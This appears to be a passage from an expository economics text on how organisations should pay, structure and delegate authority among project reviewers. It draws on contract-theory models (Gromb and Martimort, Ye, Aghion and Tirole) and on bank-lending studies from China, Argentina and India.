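Sometimes an organisation can base reviewers' pay only on their verdicts. Chade and Kovrijnykh (2016) studied this case in *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard*, using a home inspector as an example. A roof leak may not show until years after the sale, so the buyer cannot tie the inspector's pay to the condition of the house. The test results are public, so the inspector cannot lie about them, but he can carry out the tests carelessly.

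The buyer can then motivate him only if careful work changes how often houses pass. When most houses are bad, careful inspection finds more faults, so the buyer should pay for bad news. When most are good, she should pay for good news. At some point in between, careful and careless inspectors pass the same share of houses, so the buyer cannot motivate effort by paying for either verdict and goes without information that may be very valuable.

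The running example is close to that point if a careless reviewer decides by tossing a coin. When 43 per cent of projects are good, a careful reviewer approves half of all projects, the same share as a careless one. When 50 per cent are good, he approves 55 per cent, and the payment per approval would have to be 20κ for the extra five percentage points to make careful work worthwhile. Even that would work only if he could not misreport his findings. Otherwise, he could approve every project and collect the payments without doing the work.

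### Two checks by one person or by two

Gromb and Martimort also compared one expert who does two checks with two experts who do one each. In their model, all the experts are equally accurate, and a project is worth launching only if both checks are favourable. The single expert needs more than twice the rent for one check. After the first check, he is reluctant to do the second because it may only contradict what he already expects to report.

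With two experts, the organisation can compare their reports, which gives it some evidence about rejected projects without launching them. If an expert rejects a project, the organisation pays that expert only if the other rejects it too. If both approve the project and it succeeds, the organisation pays both. In the running example, two reviewers who read every project and are paid this way need a rent of 1.61κ each. Their total pay is 5.21κ per proposal, compared with 8.73κ for two reviewers in sequence, even though the sequence requires fewer reviews.

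But two experts who are paid for agreeing can reject everything unread, so that their reports always match and they earn more than they would by working. Experts who do read may also settle on a joint report afterwards, which Gromb and Martimort call horizontal collusion. They also describe vertical collusion, in which the organisation, after both experts have rejected a project, bribes one to change his report so that it no longer owes the other anything.

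The next table applies their formulas to a case where half of all projects are good and each check is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Who does the two checks | Collusion that the contract must withstand | Total rent |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | None possible | 20κ |
| Two experts | None | 4.2κ |
| Two experts | With the organisation | 6.7κ |
| Two experts | With each other and with the organisation | 33.3κ |

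The contract can withstand both kinds of collusion only if pay depends on whether the project succeeds, fails or never starts, and not on the separate reports. Each expert expects the other to carry out a check, so his own matters only if the other's is favourable, and both must be paid the high rent of a second check. A single expert is cheaper because he needs that rent for only one of his two checks.

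This argument for a single accountable reviewer holds even if reviewers don't slacken when a colleague will catch their mistakes. It applies when reviewers can coordinate and the organisation keeps their reports private. Publishing the reports makes it harder for the organisation to cheat, but it does not stop the reviewers from agreeing on what to write. In the model, the argument no longer holds if the organisation sometimes learns what would have happened to rejected projects. It can then pay each reviewer based on his own record, and two reviewers are better than one however easily they can collude.

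Gromb and Martimort model experts who work at the same time, but they report that their main results also hold when the second check takes place only after a favourable first one. The experts in their model have no stake in the project, unlike many reviewers inside a laboratory. Their payments also depend on how projects turn out. Paying reviewers according to how later reviewers treat their reports raises further problems.

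### Does hidden effort favour hierarchy?

Two published results seem to disagree about whether hidden effort favours a hierarchy. In *Organization of Project Evaluation and Implementation under Moral Hazard*, Jost and Lammers (2010) modelled two risk-neutral agents who screen projects in turn, one of whom then implements those approved. According to their abstract, moral hazard makes approval by any one agent less attractive than a hierarchy. De Paola and Scoppa (2006), in *Organizational Design, Project Selection, and Incentives*, report in their abstract that a hierarchy becomes relatively less efficient when nobody can observe effort.

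The two papers compare hierarchy with different alternatives. Jost and Lammers model two screeners in both arrangements and ask whether one approval should be enough. In De Paola and Scoppa's model, the principal (the person the agent works for) screens the agent's projects under hierarchy and lets the agent choose under decentralisation, so their question is closer to whether a proposer needs a reviewer at all. Their agent is also risk-averse, so uncertain pay has to be higher on average to be worth as much to him as certain pay.

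The worker in the first section needs a bonus of five times the cost of his effort, *c*, because effort raises his chance of a good result from 50 to 70 per cent. If a boss must approve his project and turns down a tenth of good ones, the bonus has to rise to 5.56*c*. If the worker is risk-neutral, his average pay stays at 3.5*c* because he receives the larger bonus less often. But if the value he puts on money rises only with its square root, the boss's review increases his average pay by 11 per cent. A hierarchy then has to prevent enough bad launches to cover this extra pay, the trade-off that De Paola and Scoppa describe.

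Risk aversion cannot explain Jost and Lammers' result, since their agents are risk-neutral. The rents in the running example don't explain it either, because they would lead to the opposite result. Under any-one approval, the second reviewer sees only projects that the first has rejected, of which one in nine is good. If he approved them all unread, he would be wrong about most of them, so his rent is only 1.61κ per project, compared with 7.86κ in a sequence.

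The cost of implementation is a more likely explanation. In the running example, any-one approval launches 67.5 per cent of proposals and sequential review 42.5 per cent. If the organisation cannot observe how hard the implementer works, it must pay the implementer a rent on every project launched, including the bad ones. This hidden effort therefore adds more to the cost of any-one approval than to the cost of sequential review.

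Jost and Lammers also found that, when the two agents are identical, the principal should always give implementation to the one who screens first. Giving it to a reviewer helps because someone who has to carry out the projects he approves will waste his own effort on a bad one, which works like the fine that limited liability rules out. Suppose a single reviewer in the running example also carries out the project, at a cost to him of 2.86κ, and no project succeeds without that work. A payment of 5.71κ for success is then enough to make him read carefully and do the work. The organisation can stop paying for rejections, and his rent disappears.

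The reason for making the first reviewer the executor is less clear. With the payments used here, the organisation would save more by choosing the second, as long as execution costs no more than 7.86κ. As executor, the second reviewer would have to carry out every bad project he approved, whereas the first would have to carry out only one in five of those he approved, because the second stops the rest. The best choice of executor therefore depends on which payments the organisation can make, and is a separate question from who should have formal authority to approve the project.

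## Judging a reviewer's work after later reviewers have changed it

The payments in the previous section depend on the reviewer's own verdict and on how the project turned out. Once several people have worked on a request, the organisation may no longer know what the first verdict was. For example, an engineer recommends a training run, a scientist rewrites the recommendation, a director signs it, and the file records only the director's decision. In a preliminary draft from July 2026, Ye works out how the organisation can still reward the engineer for careful work.

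### Two ways to judge a first report

In Ye's model, a project is equally likely to be good or bad. The first reviewer decides in private whether to work carefully, at a cost of κ, and then reports that the project is good or bad. Careful work raises the probability that her report is correct by Δ. Later reviewers take turns. Each has some evidence of his own, sees an earlier verdict, and keeps or reverses it. They care only about reaching the right answer. Because they cannot see whether the first reviewer worked carefully, they treat every first report as careful. The organisation pays the first reviewer under a rule it announced in advance, using whatever records survive. She has limited liability, and the organisation caps her pay.

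Two probabilities describe what the later reviewers do to her report. Preservation, *S*, is the probability that the final decision is correct when her report was correct, and repair, *R*, is the same probability when her report was wrong.

If the organisation eventually learns whether the final decision was right, it can pay her a bonus when it was. With a first report that is correct with probability *α*, the final decision is correct with probability

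*αS* + (1 − *α*)*R*.

Careful work raises *α* by Δ, so it raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by Δ(*S* − *R*). When later reviewers repair nearly every mistake, *R* is close to *S*, so she earns the bonus almost as often without working.

An organisation that never learns the truth can compare her report with the final decision and pay her when the two agree. A correct report survives with probability *S*. A wrong one survives only if nobody repairs it, which has probability 1 − *R*. The two therefore agree with probability

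*αS* + (1 − *α*)(1 − *R*),

and careful work raises this by Δ(*S* + *R* − 1).

The bonus is κ divided by the increase, so a larger increase means a smaller bonus. The increase for agreement is larger by Δ(2*R* − 1), which is positive when *R* is above one half. A report that survives was probably right if later reviewers repair most mistakes, but survival is weak evidence if they miss most of them, because a careless report then usually survives too.

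This ranking assumes that both increases are positive. With *S* at 0.6 and *R* at 0.3, a wrong report would survive 70 per cent of the time and a correct one 60 per cent, so a bonus for agreement would reward carelessness.

For example, a first reviewer might be right 70 per cent of the time if she works and 50 per cent if she does not, so Δ is 0.2. Later reviewers might preserve 95 per cent of her correct reports and fix 60 per cent of her mistakes.

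| What the organisation compares | Effect of careful work | Bonus needed | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision with the truth | 0.07 | 14.3κ | 12.1κ |
| First report with the final decision | 0.11 | 9.1κ | 7.1κ |
| First report with the truth | 0.20 | 5κ | 3.5κ |

If careful work costs her $10,000, the three bonuses are about $143,000, $91,000 and $50,000. A laboratory that caps a reviewer's pay at $100,000 per project could not motivate her with the first bonus. Ye proves that no record of later reviews can do better than the direct check in the last row.

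The first and last rows require the same knowledge of how the project turned out. They differ only in that somebody kept the original report in the last row, and keeping it cuts the bonus by about two-thirds.

If later reviewers repaired 80 per cent of her mistakes instead of 60, the final decision would be right 90.5 per cent of the time, up from 84.5. The bonus for a correct final decision would rise to 33κ, while the bonus for agreement would fall to 6.7κ.

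### Longer chains and copied reports

Ye also tracks *S* and *R* along a chain in which each reviewer sees only the previous reviewer's verdict and one piece of his own evidence. A reviewer's verdict then depends on his predecessor's only when his own evidence is too weak to settle the question. In Ye's numerical example, this is true of the second reviewer 57 per cent of the time. If careful work makes the first report 10 percentage points more accurate, the second reviewer's verdict becomes only 5.7 points more accurate, and the third reviewer's improves by only part of that.

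In the example, the first reviewer is right 65 per cent of the time with effort and 55 per cent without. The table gives the results for chains of different lengths, with the bonuses worked out from Ye's figures. A direct check of the first report would need a bonus of 10κ for every chain length.

| Later reviewers | Final decision correct | Mistakes repaired | Bonus if the final decision is correct | Bonus if first and last agree |
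|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 31% | 18κ | 55κ |
| 2 | 69% | 45% | 27κ | 37κ |
| 3 | 70% | 53% | 37κ | 31κ |
| 5 | 72% | 61% | 62κ | 26κ |
| 10 | 73% | 69% | 150κ | 22κ |
| 20 | 75% | 73% | 429κ | 20κ |

Agreement becomes the better measure once there are three later reviewers, when the repair rate passes one half. If the organisation can pay at most 40κ, it can use only the correctness of the final decision when there is one later reviewer, and only agreement when there are four or more.

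The final decision in this chain is right at most 77 per cent of the time, however many people review the project. The organisation therefore still makes many mistakes even when the chain is so long that the first reviewer's effort no longer affects the result. A manager who sees a mediocre record of decisions after a long chain of reviews can't conclude that the first reviewer was careless.

The ranking reverses if later reviewers copy the first report. In the same example, a first report that is at least 77 per cent reliable outweighs any evidence a single later reviewer could have, so each of them sensibly repeats it. *S* is then 1 and *R* is 0. Because the final decision always matches the first report, checking it against the truth measures the first reviewer's work perfectly. Agreement doesn't measure her work at all, since it is certain whatever she reports. Later reviewers who sign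 without reading produce the same figures. On the Sydney children's wards, where the second nurse almost always knew the first nurse's answer before checking, a bonus for agreement would probably have rewarded careful and careless nurses nearly alike.

If all reviewers can see every earlier verdict, two matching verdicts in a row can be enough to make everyone afterwards copy them, so the first report keeps some influence however long the chain. If each reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time, *S* settles at about 0.95 and *R* at about 0.59, close to those in the first example. Agreement is the better measure in such a chain only if each reviewer is right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

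Real reviewers may copy less than the model predicts. Ye cites an experiment by Angrisani and colleagues in which people gave too little weight to their predecessors' choices. Reviewers like these would repair more mistakes, which favours paying for agreement.

### When a rejection ends the review

In Ye's setting, later reviewers can reverse a verdict in either direction, but in sequential review a rejection is final. The repair rate for wrongful rejections is therefore zero, and a rejection always matches the final decision. A first reviewer paid a bonus for agreeing with the final decision would reject every project unread, because that guarantees the bonus.

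The organisation can avoid this problem by paying the first reviewer one amount for a rejection and another for an approval that the next reviewer upholds. In the running example, with a careful second reviewer, the cheapest such payments are 4.49κ for a rejection and 8.16κ for an upheld approval. The first reviewer's rent is then 4.49κ, compared with 2.86κ if the organisation waits to see whether approved projects succeed before paying her.

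Alternatively, the organisation could send a random share of rejected projects to the second reviewer without telling him what the first decided. A few extra reviews would give it some evidence about wrongful rejections, without it having to launch any projects that a reviewer has turned down.

### Reviewers who predict the decision

Ye assumes that the first reviewer reports what she finds. But a bonus for agreeing with the final decision can give her a reason to report something else, because she earns it however she achieves the match.

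In the first example, a careful reviewer agrees with the final decision 78.5 per cent of the time and a careless one 67.5 per cent. The bonus of 9.1κ just covers the effort of being careful. If a reviewer can match the final decision more than 67.5 per cent of the time without reading, perhaps because she knows which teams the director favours, she will stop reading.

The mix of proposals can have the same effect. If 60 per cent of projects are good and *S* and *R* stay the same, approving everything unread would match the final decision 73 per cent of the time, so the bonus would have to double to about 18κ. If 80 per cent are good, unread approval would match it 84 per cent of the time, more often than careful work does, and no bonus for agreement alone would make her read and report honestly. Ye extends the model to unequal shares of good and bad projects and finds that the organisation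 should then reward particular combinations of first and last verdicts instead of agreement in general. A first verdict that goes against the common expectation and survives may deserve a larger bonus than one that matches it.

Economists studied this temptation before Ye's paper. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that when a firm relies on supervisors' opinions to judge its workers, the workers lean towards what their supervisors think. The firm may then do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. A plain bonus for agreement does not secure both when workers can predict the final decision.

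Reviewers who want to look competent may conform even without a bonus. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) gives an example, adapted here to project review, in which half of all reviewers are able and half are not. Able reviewers always recognise a good project but can only guess about a bad one, while the others always guess. Half of the projects are good, and the organisation eventually learns which ones, even among those it rejected.

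If the organisation sees each verdict and expects honest reports, it will think a reviewer has a two-in-three chance of being able if she approved a good project, and no chance if she rejected one. If the project was bad, it will put the chance at one in two whatever her verdict. Approving therefore makes her look better than rejecting if the project is good and no worse if it is bad, so she will approve even when her evidence is unfavourable. Her verdicts are then right half the time. If the organisation sees only whether she was right, and not what she recommended, she does best to follow her evidence, and she is right 62.5 per cent of the time.

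The problem depends on how uneven reviewers' skill is between good and bad projects. In this example, it disappears if able reviewers also recognise at least three-quarters of bad projects. The organisation should then look at the verdicts, because they help it identify able reviewers. Prat also shows that conformity is harder to deter when the organisation is less likely to learn the consequences. This is a difficulty for Ye's proposal, since organisations usually pay for agreement because they cannot learn the truth.

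The US Federal Reserve provides a field test of how people behave when they know others will read their words. Members of its interest-rate committee, the FOMC, believed that the tapes of their meetings were erased until October 1993, when the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had been keeping transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares how newer and more experienced members changed, on the theory that newer members have more of a reputation to build.

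In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newer members began to use more figures and cover more topics than their experienced colleagues. In the less scripted discussion of interest rates, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and dissented less. They also gained more influence over what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, later talked about. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. However, they measured what members talked about, and influence over a discussion is only indirect evidence of better information. They also note that, in theory, people who know how able they are may instead take contrary positions to show confidence.

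Collusion is a more direct threat to a bonus for agreement. In Ye's model, later reviewers have no reason to do the first reviewer a favour, but colleagues often do. If the last reviewer in the first example confirmed one report in five without reading it, the repair rate would fall from 60 to 48 per cent. The organisation would probably not notice the favours, because a high rate of agreement could also mean that the first reviewer was doing excellent work. Checking the final decision against the truth would again be the better measure.

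### Which records to keep

The reviewer's first report is the most valuable record, but only if nobody can change it. An organisation should store it with her name and the date before anyone else comments. If she can revise it after hearing the director's opinion, she may change it to match the final decision, and a later check against the truth would then measure the director's judgement instead of hers. She should be free to change her mind, but she should record the change in a new entry and leave the old one in place.

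Ideally, the next reviewer should record his own verdict before reading the previous reviewer's. The organisation can then see whether he reached the same conclusion independently, and it loses none of her information because he still reads her reasons before settling on a final view. Recording his verdict first also makes it harder for him to confirm her report as a favour, unless the two of them talk beforehand.

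Keeping a record of the intermediate verdicts can reduce the reviewer's pay. Suppose three reviewers judge a project in turn, each seeing all earlier verdicts and each right 70 per cent of the time when careful. If the second agrees with the first, the third goes along with them. If the second disagrees, the third follows his own evidence. This restores the first verdict on 21 per cent of projects, whether that verdict was right or wrong, so the organisation learns nothing about the first reviewer's work from these cases. If it kept only the first and last verdicts, it would have to pay her a bonus of 12.5κ whenever they matched, including in these cases, at an average of 9.9κ per project. If it also kept the middle verdict, it could pay the same bonus only when the second reviewer agreed with her, and the average would fall to 7.3κ.

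The organisation should also link each report to the project's result and, where there is no result, investigate the truth directly in some cases. In the first example, a bonus of 20κ would be enough if the organisation checked a random quarter of first reports. Average pay would still be 3.5κ, half of what a bonus for agreement requires, though the investigations would add to the cost.

The organisation can also use checked cases to estimate *S* and *R*, as Ye suggests, and so find out whether agreement is a good measure at all. Many organisations have too little data for this. To distinguish a repair rate of 60 per cent from 50 per cent with the usual statistical confidence, an organisation would need at least 90 mistaken first reports, or about 300 projects if the first reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time. A laboratory that approves a few large runs a year would do better to check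 each first report against what happened than to rely on a formula for agreement.

An organisation can keep too many records. The Fed's experience suggests preserving the written assessments that people prepare in advance and leaving the discussion between reviewers off the record. Prat's findings also favour delay, so the organisation can lock a first report on the day the reviewer files it but wait until the project has produced results before using it to judge her. Many governments follow a similar rule. Sweden, for example, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

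An organisation cannot judge the last reviewer's work by comparing his verdict with a later one, because nobody reviews the project after him. It can judge his work only by the project's result or by a direct investigation of his decision.

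## Who should hold the authority to decide

The last reviewer usually has the right to commit the organisation to a project, but often knows less about it than the people who proposed it. A head of research may spend an hour on a plan that took a team a month to write. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If the head of research knows too little to improve on the team's recommendation, it is sensible for her to approve it, and the team has real authority.

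Rubber-stamping has so far meant a failure of effort, but in Aghion and Tirole's model it is the best an uninformed superior can do. She may even gain from being uninformed, because her subordinates then work harder.

### A superior and a subordinate who both investigate

A superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that neither person would pick one blindly. The superior earns *B* from her favourite project, and the subordinate gets a private benefit *b*, such as experience or recognition, from his. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering. With probability *α* they prefer the same one. Otherwise, each person's favourite is worth nothing to the other.

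The superior has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by putting more effort into investigating. The subordinate's wage is fixed, so only the choice of project motivates him.

If the superior holds formal authority, she picks her favourite project whenever she is informed. If only her subordinate is informed, she accepts his recommendation, which is worth *αB* to her on average. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of effort, her expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* and his is *Eαb* + (1 − *E*)*eb*.

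If she delegates, he picks his favourite project when he is informed and otherwise follows her suggestion. Her expected benefit is then *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*, and his is *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eαb*.

His reason to investigate is the difference that being informed makes to him. Under her authority, this is

(1 − *E*)*b*,

because his knowledge counts only when she has none. The more she investigates, the less he does. Under delegation he gets *b* if he is informed and *Eαb* if he is not, a difference of

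(1 − *αE*)*b*,

which is larger as long as they sometimes disagree. He therefore investigates more. She investigates less, because she can no longer overrule him, and his project goes ahead even when both are informed and she would prefer another.

When a superior supervises the choice of project more closely, the subordinate does less work. Nobody knows which project is best until someone has looked, so the superior's work replaces the subordinate's. Closer supervision improves behaviour when everybody knows in advance what bad behaviour looks like. For example, people become more honest when a tax inspector checks more returns.

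### A numerical case

Suppose *B* is $1 million, the superior's effort costs her $1 million × *E*², and the subordinate's effort costs him 0.625*b* × *e*². If she holds authority, their best choices are *E* = 0.5(1 − *αe*) and *e* = 0.8(1 − *E*). If she delegates, the best choices are *E* = 0.5(1 − *e*) and *e* = 0.8(1 − *αE*). The table gives the solutions for three levels of agreement.

| Chance that both prefer the same project | Who decides | Superior informed | Subordinate informed | Superior's payoff after effort |
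|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Superior | 44% | 44% | $309,000 |
| 25% | Subordinate | 11% | 78% | $207,000 |
| 50% | Superior | 38% | 50% | $391,000 |
| 50% | Subordinate | 13% | 75% | $391,000 |
| 75% | Superior | 29% | 57% | $510,000 |
| 75% | Subordinate | 14% | 71% | $556,000 |

With these costs, the superior should keep the decision if she and her subordinate agree less than half the time, and delegate it if they agree more often. If they agree 75 per cent of the time, she gains $46,000 by delegating. The subordinate is informed more often, she spends less time investigating, and his choice usually suits her.

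Delegation can also reduce the subordinate's effort. Suppose he already knows of a pet project that is worth 0.8*b* to him but loses money for his superior. If he has the right to decide, he can choose it without investigating. At 75 per cent agreement, his chance of being informed would fall from 57 per cent under her authority to 16 per cent under his. Aghion and Tirole recommend ruling out such a project in advance, or keeping a veto that applies only to it.

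Formal authority also affects what the subordinate tells his superior. He may know something that would make her investigation easier, such as which few projects deserve a look. If she holds authority and becomes informed, he gets *αb* on average instead of the *eb* he would otherwise expect, so he tells her only if *α* exceeds *e*. In the example, he tells her at 75 per cent agreement but not at 25 per cent. When he holds authority, he always tells her, because he relies on her knowledge only when he has none of his own. A superior who keeps control because she distrusts her subordinate should therefore expect to hear less from him.

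Delegation may be worthwhile even if it does not change effort, because a subordinate who values control over a decision will accept lower pay or less authority over other decisions in exchange. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior should give up the decisions that matter little to her and a great deal to the subordinate. They note that firms commonly let divisions handle purchasing, manufacturing and short-term investment, while headquarters keeps control of long-term investment, advertising and union negotiations, which affect the rest of the firm.

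### Holding authority without using it often

A superior who keeps formal authority can still encourage initiative if she has little time to interfere. If investigating took the superior in the example twice as much effort, her payoff at 75 per cent agreement would rise from $510,000 to $557,000, about as much as she could get by delegating. Her chance of being informed would fall to 12 per cent and her subordinate's would rise to 71 per cent. At 25 per cent agreement, the same change would cut her payoff from $309,000 to $247,000.

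A manager's promise not to interfere with her subordinates' decisions is not credible on its own, because she would break it whenever she had time. Aghion and Tirole therefore find that a firm should keep her busy by giving her more subordinates than would be profitable if their effort were fixed. A manager who deals with many subordinates over time can also build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters.

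Having several superiors can work in the same way. If two superiors share the gain from a project equally, each relies partly on the other, as reviewers do in the effort-dilution model. At 75 per cent agreement, the chance that at least one superior is informed falls from 29 per cent with one superior to 22 per cent with two, while the subordinate's chance of being informed rises from 57 to 62 per cent. Diluted review is therefore less harmful when the subordinate's own search matters most. This result depends on how much effort investigating takes. If a little investigation takes no effort but more is impossible, a second superior adds scrutiny and discourages the subordinate. Superiors with conflicting aims may also investigate more, since none can trust another's recommendation, and a project is more likely to be blocked if each of them has a veto.

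The superior can also let the subordinate start without approval but keep the right to stop him at a cost. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. She will intervene only when the alternative is worth more than the cost of stopping. Suppose she is informed 40 per cent of the time, they agree on half of projects, and stopping is worthwhile in half of their disagreements. Being informed is then worth 0.7*b* to the subordinate, compared with 0.6*b* if he needs prior approval and 0.8*b* if she can never intervene.

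### When the chosen project still needs work

In Aghion and Tirole's model, all the effort goes into finding a good project. In *Delegation and Incentives*, Bester and Krähmer (2008) studied the effort a subordinate puts into carrying out a project after it is chosen. They found that delegating the choice of project is never optimal if limited liability protects the subordinate.

The reason is easiest to see when both people know the projects equally well. A superior who keeps the right to choose can offer the same bonus and choose the same project as if she had delegated, so she cannot do worse. If the subordinate would work much harder on his favourite, she can choose it herself. She gives up only what he would have paid for the right to choose, and limited liability stops her from collecting that payment.

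This argument fails when the subordinate can discover projects that the superior would never find. A laboratory that depends on its teams for research ideas has much more reason to delegate than one that is choosing among well-understood projects and mainly struggles to get people to execute them carefully.

In Jost and Lammers's model, the person who screens a project also carries it out, and the burden of doing so discourages bad approvals. Berkovitch, Israel and Spiegel (2010), in *A Double Moral Hazard Model of Organization Design*, gave the two jobs to different people and found that an organisation that executes projects well may choose them badly. In their model, a manager recommends two projects to a board, and two agents carry them out if the board accepts. The manager prefers expensive projects, perhaps because they bring him prestige, and can hide cheaper ones from the board.

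The firm can give each agent full responsibility for one project, which is a divisional structure, or one task, such as production or marketing, on both projects, which is a functional structure. Suppose that a successful project returns $1 million and that agents receive a bonus only if it succeeds. With the simplest version of the paper's effort costs, the board does best to pay out half the return as bonuses under either structure. An agent who receives the whole $500,000 works hard enough to give the project a 50 per cent chance of success, while two agents who get $250,000 each give it only a 25 per cent chance. Before any investment, the average profit per project is $250,000 in the divisional firm and $125,000 in the functional one.

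Now suppose that an expensive project needs an investment of $200,000 and a cheap one needs nothing. The divisional firm makes $50,000 on an expensive project, so its board approves it. The manager expects this and never mentions the cheap ones. The functional firm would lose $75,000 on an expensive project, so its board would refuse it. The manager therefore recommends cheap projects if he has found any, and each makes $125,000. Although the functional firm executes projects less well, it earns more if the manager finds cheap projects more than 40 per cent of the time.

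The board has formal authority under both structures. In the divisional firm, its approval is weak protection because it sees only what the manager proposes and would rather approve any profitable project than none. Weakening execution is a drastic remedy, and a board that could stick to a minimum return above $50,000 would do better. Berkovitch and colleagues note that if losses damaged the manager's reputation enough to make him avoid unprofitable projects, the firm would not need the board's formal approval.

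### Projects that affect each other

Authority is harder to allocate when one project can help another. Suppose one team's training run produces data that a second team could use. The first team can run the job however suits it best, or spend time saving the data in a form the second team needs. Coleff and Ivars (2025), in *Organizational Design*, call the first choice selfish and the second cooperative. In their model, an owner decides who makes this choice for each of two linked projects. The candidates are a chief executive, whose effort helps both projects, and two specialists, who each work on one. Everyone receives a share of profits from the projects they work on and any project they have authority over.

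If the specialists are more productive than the chief executive, each should normally decide about their own project, because control gives them more reason to work on it. When cooperation is very valuable, each should instead decide about the other's project. The second team's leader would then decide how the first team saves its data, and would have a strong reason to make the data useful.

Letting a more productive chief executive decide about both projects is the natural choice, but it causes a problem when cooperation is moderately valuable. The owner wants cooperation, but it is worthwhile only if the chief executive works hard to make the projects succeed. Because she would have to do that work herself, she chooses selfishly. The owner can accept this, or give the specialists authority over each other's projects, in which case the chief executive works less hard. Under a third option,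 which the paper calls hierarchical delegation, the chief executive decides about one project and the specialist who works on it decides about the other.

Coleff and Ivars interpret Facebook's 2018 reorganisation as a case of hierarchical delegation. The company had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 and let their founders run them independently. In the reorganisation, it brought the apps into one unit and put former Facebook executives in charge of the two acquisitions. Mark Zuckerberg kept strategic control of the main Facebook app, while the manager of that app gained influence over the others. Posts on Instagram could then appear automatically on Facebook, which increased the main app's traffic. The case fits the model, but Coleff and Ivars chose it and rely on anecdotal evidence. A company might also merge its apps to save money.

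### Making loan officers answer for their ratings

Researchers can test parts of this theory with bank records, which show who judged each borrower, who approved the loan and whether the borrower repaid. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, studied a large state-owned bank in China that changed its procedures after the country joined the World Trade Organization. Before the reform, groups of loan officers rated each borrower's risk, and branch executives signed the reports. Afterwards, the individual officer who produced a rating signed it and could be held liable if an inaccurate rating led to bad loans.

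The study compares 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 from 2004 to 2006. Ratings run from 1 for the riskiest borrowers to 8 for the safest. The table gives the share of loans that borrowers repaid in full and on time. It leaves out ratings 1 and 2, which the bank almost never gave before the reform.

| Rating | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 73% |
| 4 | 53% | 80% |
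| 5 | 49% | 86% |
| 6 | 47% | 92% |
| 7 | 56% | 95% |
| 8 | 62% | 100% |

Before the reform, a borrower with a rating of 6 was less likely to repay on time than one with a rating of 3. Afterwards, repayment rose steadily with the rating. Qian and colleagues found that, after controlling for borrowers' finances and other differences, a one-point higher rating was associated with a 2.5 percentage point higher chance of full repayment after the reform, and with no difference before it. Interest rates also became better predictors of repayment, which suggests that the bank knew more about its borrowers and wasn't just recording what its staff already knew.

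Total repayments rose from 54 to 87 per cent, but China's economy was also doing better, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the reform. A stronger economy alone would not explain why ratings began to separate good borrowers from bad ones. Still, there was no bank without the reform to compare against, and other changes in those years may have contributed.

The study comes close to separating the effect of personal accountability from the effect of the number of layers. The bank made individual officers sign the reports at each step of lending, from the first investigation onwards, but kept the later steps. *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019) describes the reform as moving loan approval from a committee to an individual, but a committee chaired by the branch president still voted on each loan. Making individuals answer for their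 own reports can therefore improve the information in a sequence of reviews without replacing the sequence. The signature had to come from the person who did the work, since the old ratings were uninformative even with executives' signatures.

Accountability also brought rewards for good performance. Among 299 loan officers, those whose loans had performed one standard deviation better were about 23 percentage points more likely to be promoted. The officers also gained control over their own ratings, so the study cannot separate the effect of being accountable for a rating from the effect of having sole control over it.

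### Distance and added layers

Even a careful report may lose some of its value as it passes up the hierarchy. Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, examined the files of all 424 corporate borrowers of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. A loan officer collected objective information, such as profits in audited accounts, and subjective information, such as a grade for the quality of the firm's management. The bank's rules then determined which of up to five levels would approve the loan.

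Higher-level approvers relied less on the officer's subjective judgement and more on the firm's accounts when deciding how much to lend. The difference remained when Liberti and Mian compared firms assessed by the same officer and controlled for the characteristics the bank used to assign cases, so it did not arise simply because better officers handled the loans approved at lower levels.

Such a shift is sensible if judgements become less reliable as officers pass them up to managers. Suppose an officer gives equal weight to the accounts, her own impression and what is normal for similar firms. If the variance of the error in her impression triples by the time it reaches a manager, the manager should reduce its weight from one third to 14 per cent and raise the weight on the accounts to 43 per cent. The officer may also put less work into forming an impression that somebody else will discount,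 as in Aghion and Tirole's model, or she may slant what she reports. The study does not distinguish between these explanations, or show whether the loans approved higher up turned out worse.

Distance mattered more than rank. The change came suddenly between the second and third levels, and only when the approver worked in a different region from the loan officer. Experienced officers' judgements also lost less of their influence. In the Chinese bank after the reform, ratings predicted repayment better when the officer and the branch president had worked together longer. An extra approval may therefore lose less information if the approver works near the first reviewer and knows them well, though closeness also makes it easier to trade favours.

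Skrastins and Vig used data on about 2,000 branches of a large Indian bank to measure how lending changed when a branch gained a level of management. This happened when a branch's deposits and loans stayed above a fixed threshold for eight quarters in a row, and the bank upgraded it and put a more senior manager in charge. The researchers compared upgraded branches with others in the same district and quarter. They looked at loans small enough for even the lowest-level branch to approve, so the new manager's higher approval limit made no difference to these loans.

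After an upgrade, branches issued 9.9 per cent less in new loans. Delinquencies on those loans were 30 per cent higher and returns 15 per cent lower. A stricter review would normally reduce both lending and defaults, so the combination suggests the branches had become worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. Loan sizes also became more uniform, as they would if staff knew less about each borrower.

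As far as Skrastins and Vig report, the upgrade changed the layers without making anyone newly and personally liable for small loans. It therefore comes closer to testing layers alone, although a more senior manager arrived at the same time. In Berg's study, by contrast, the added reviewer answered for defaults and had no stake in lending volume, and defaults fell. Neither study varied accountability and layers separately. A bank could do so by randomly assigning some branches to name one person who answers for each loan, others to add a layer, and others to do both.

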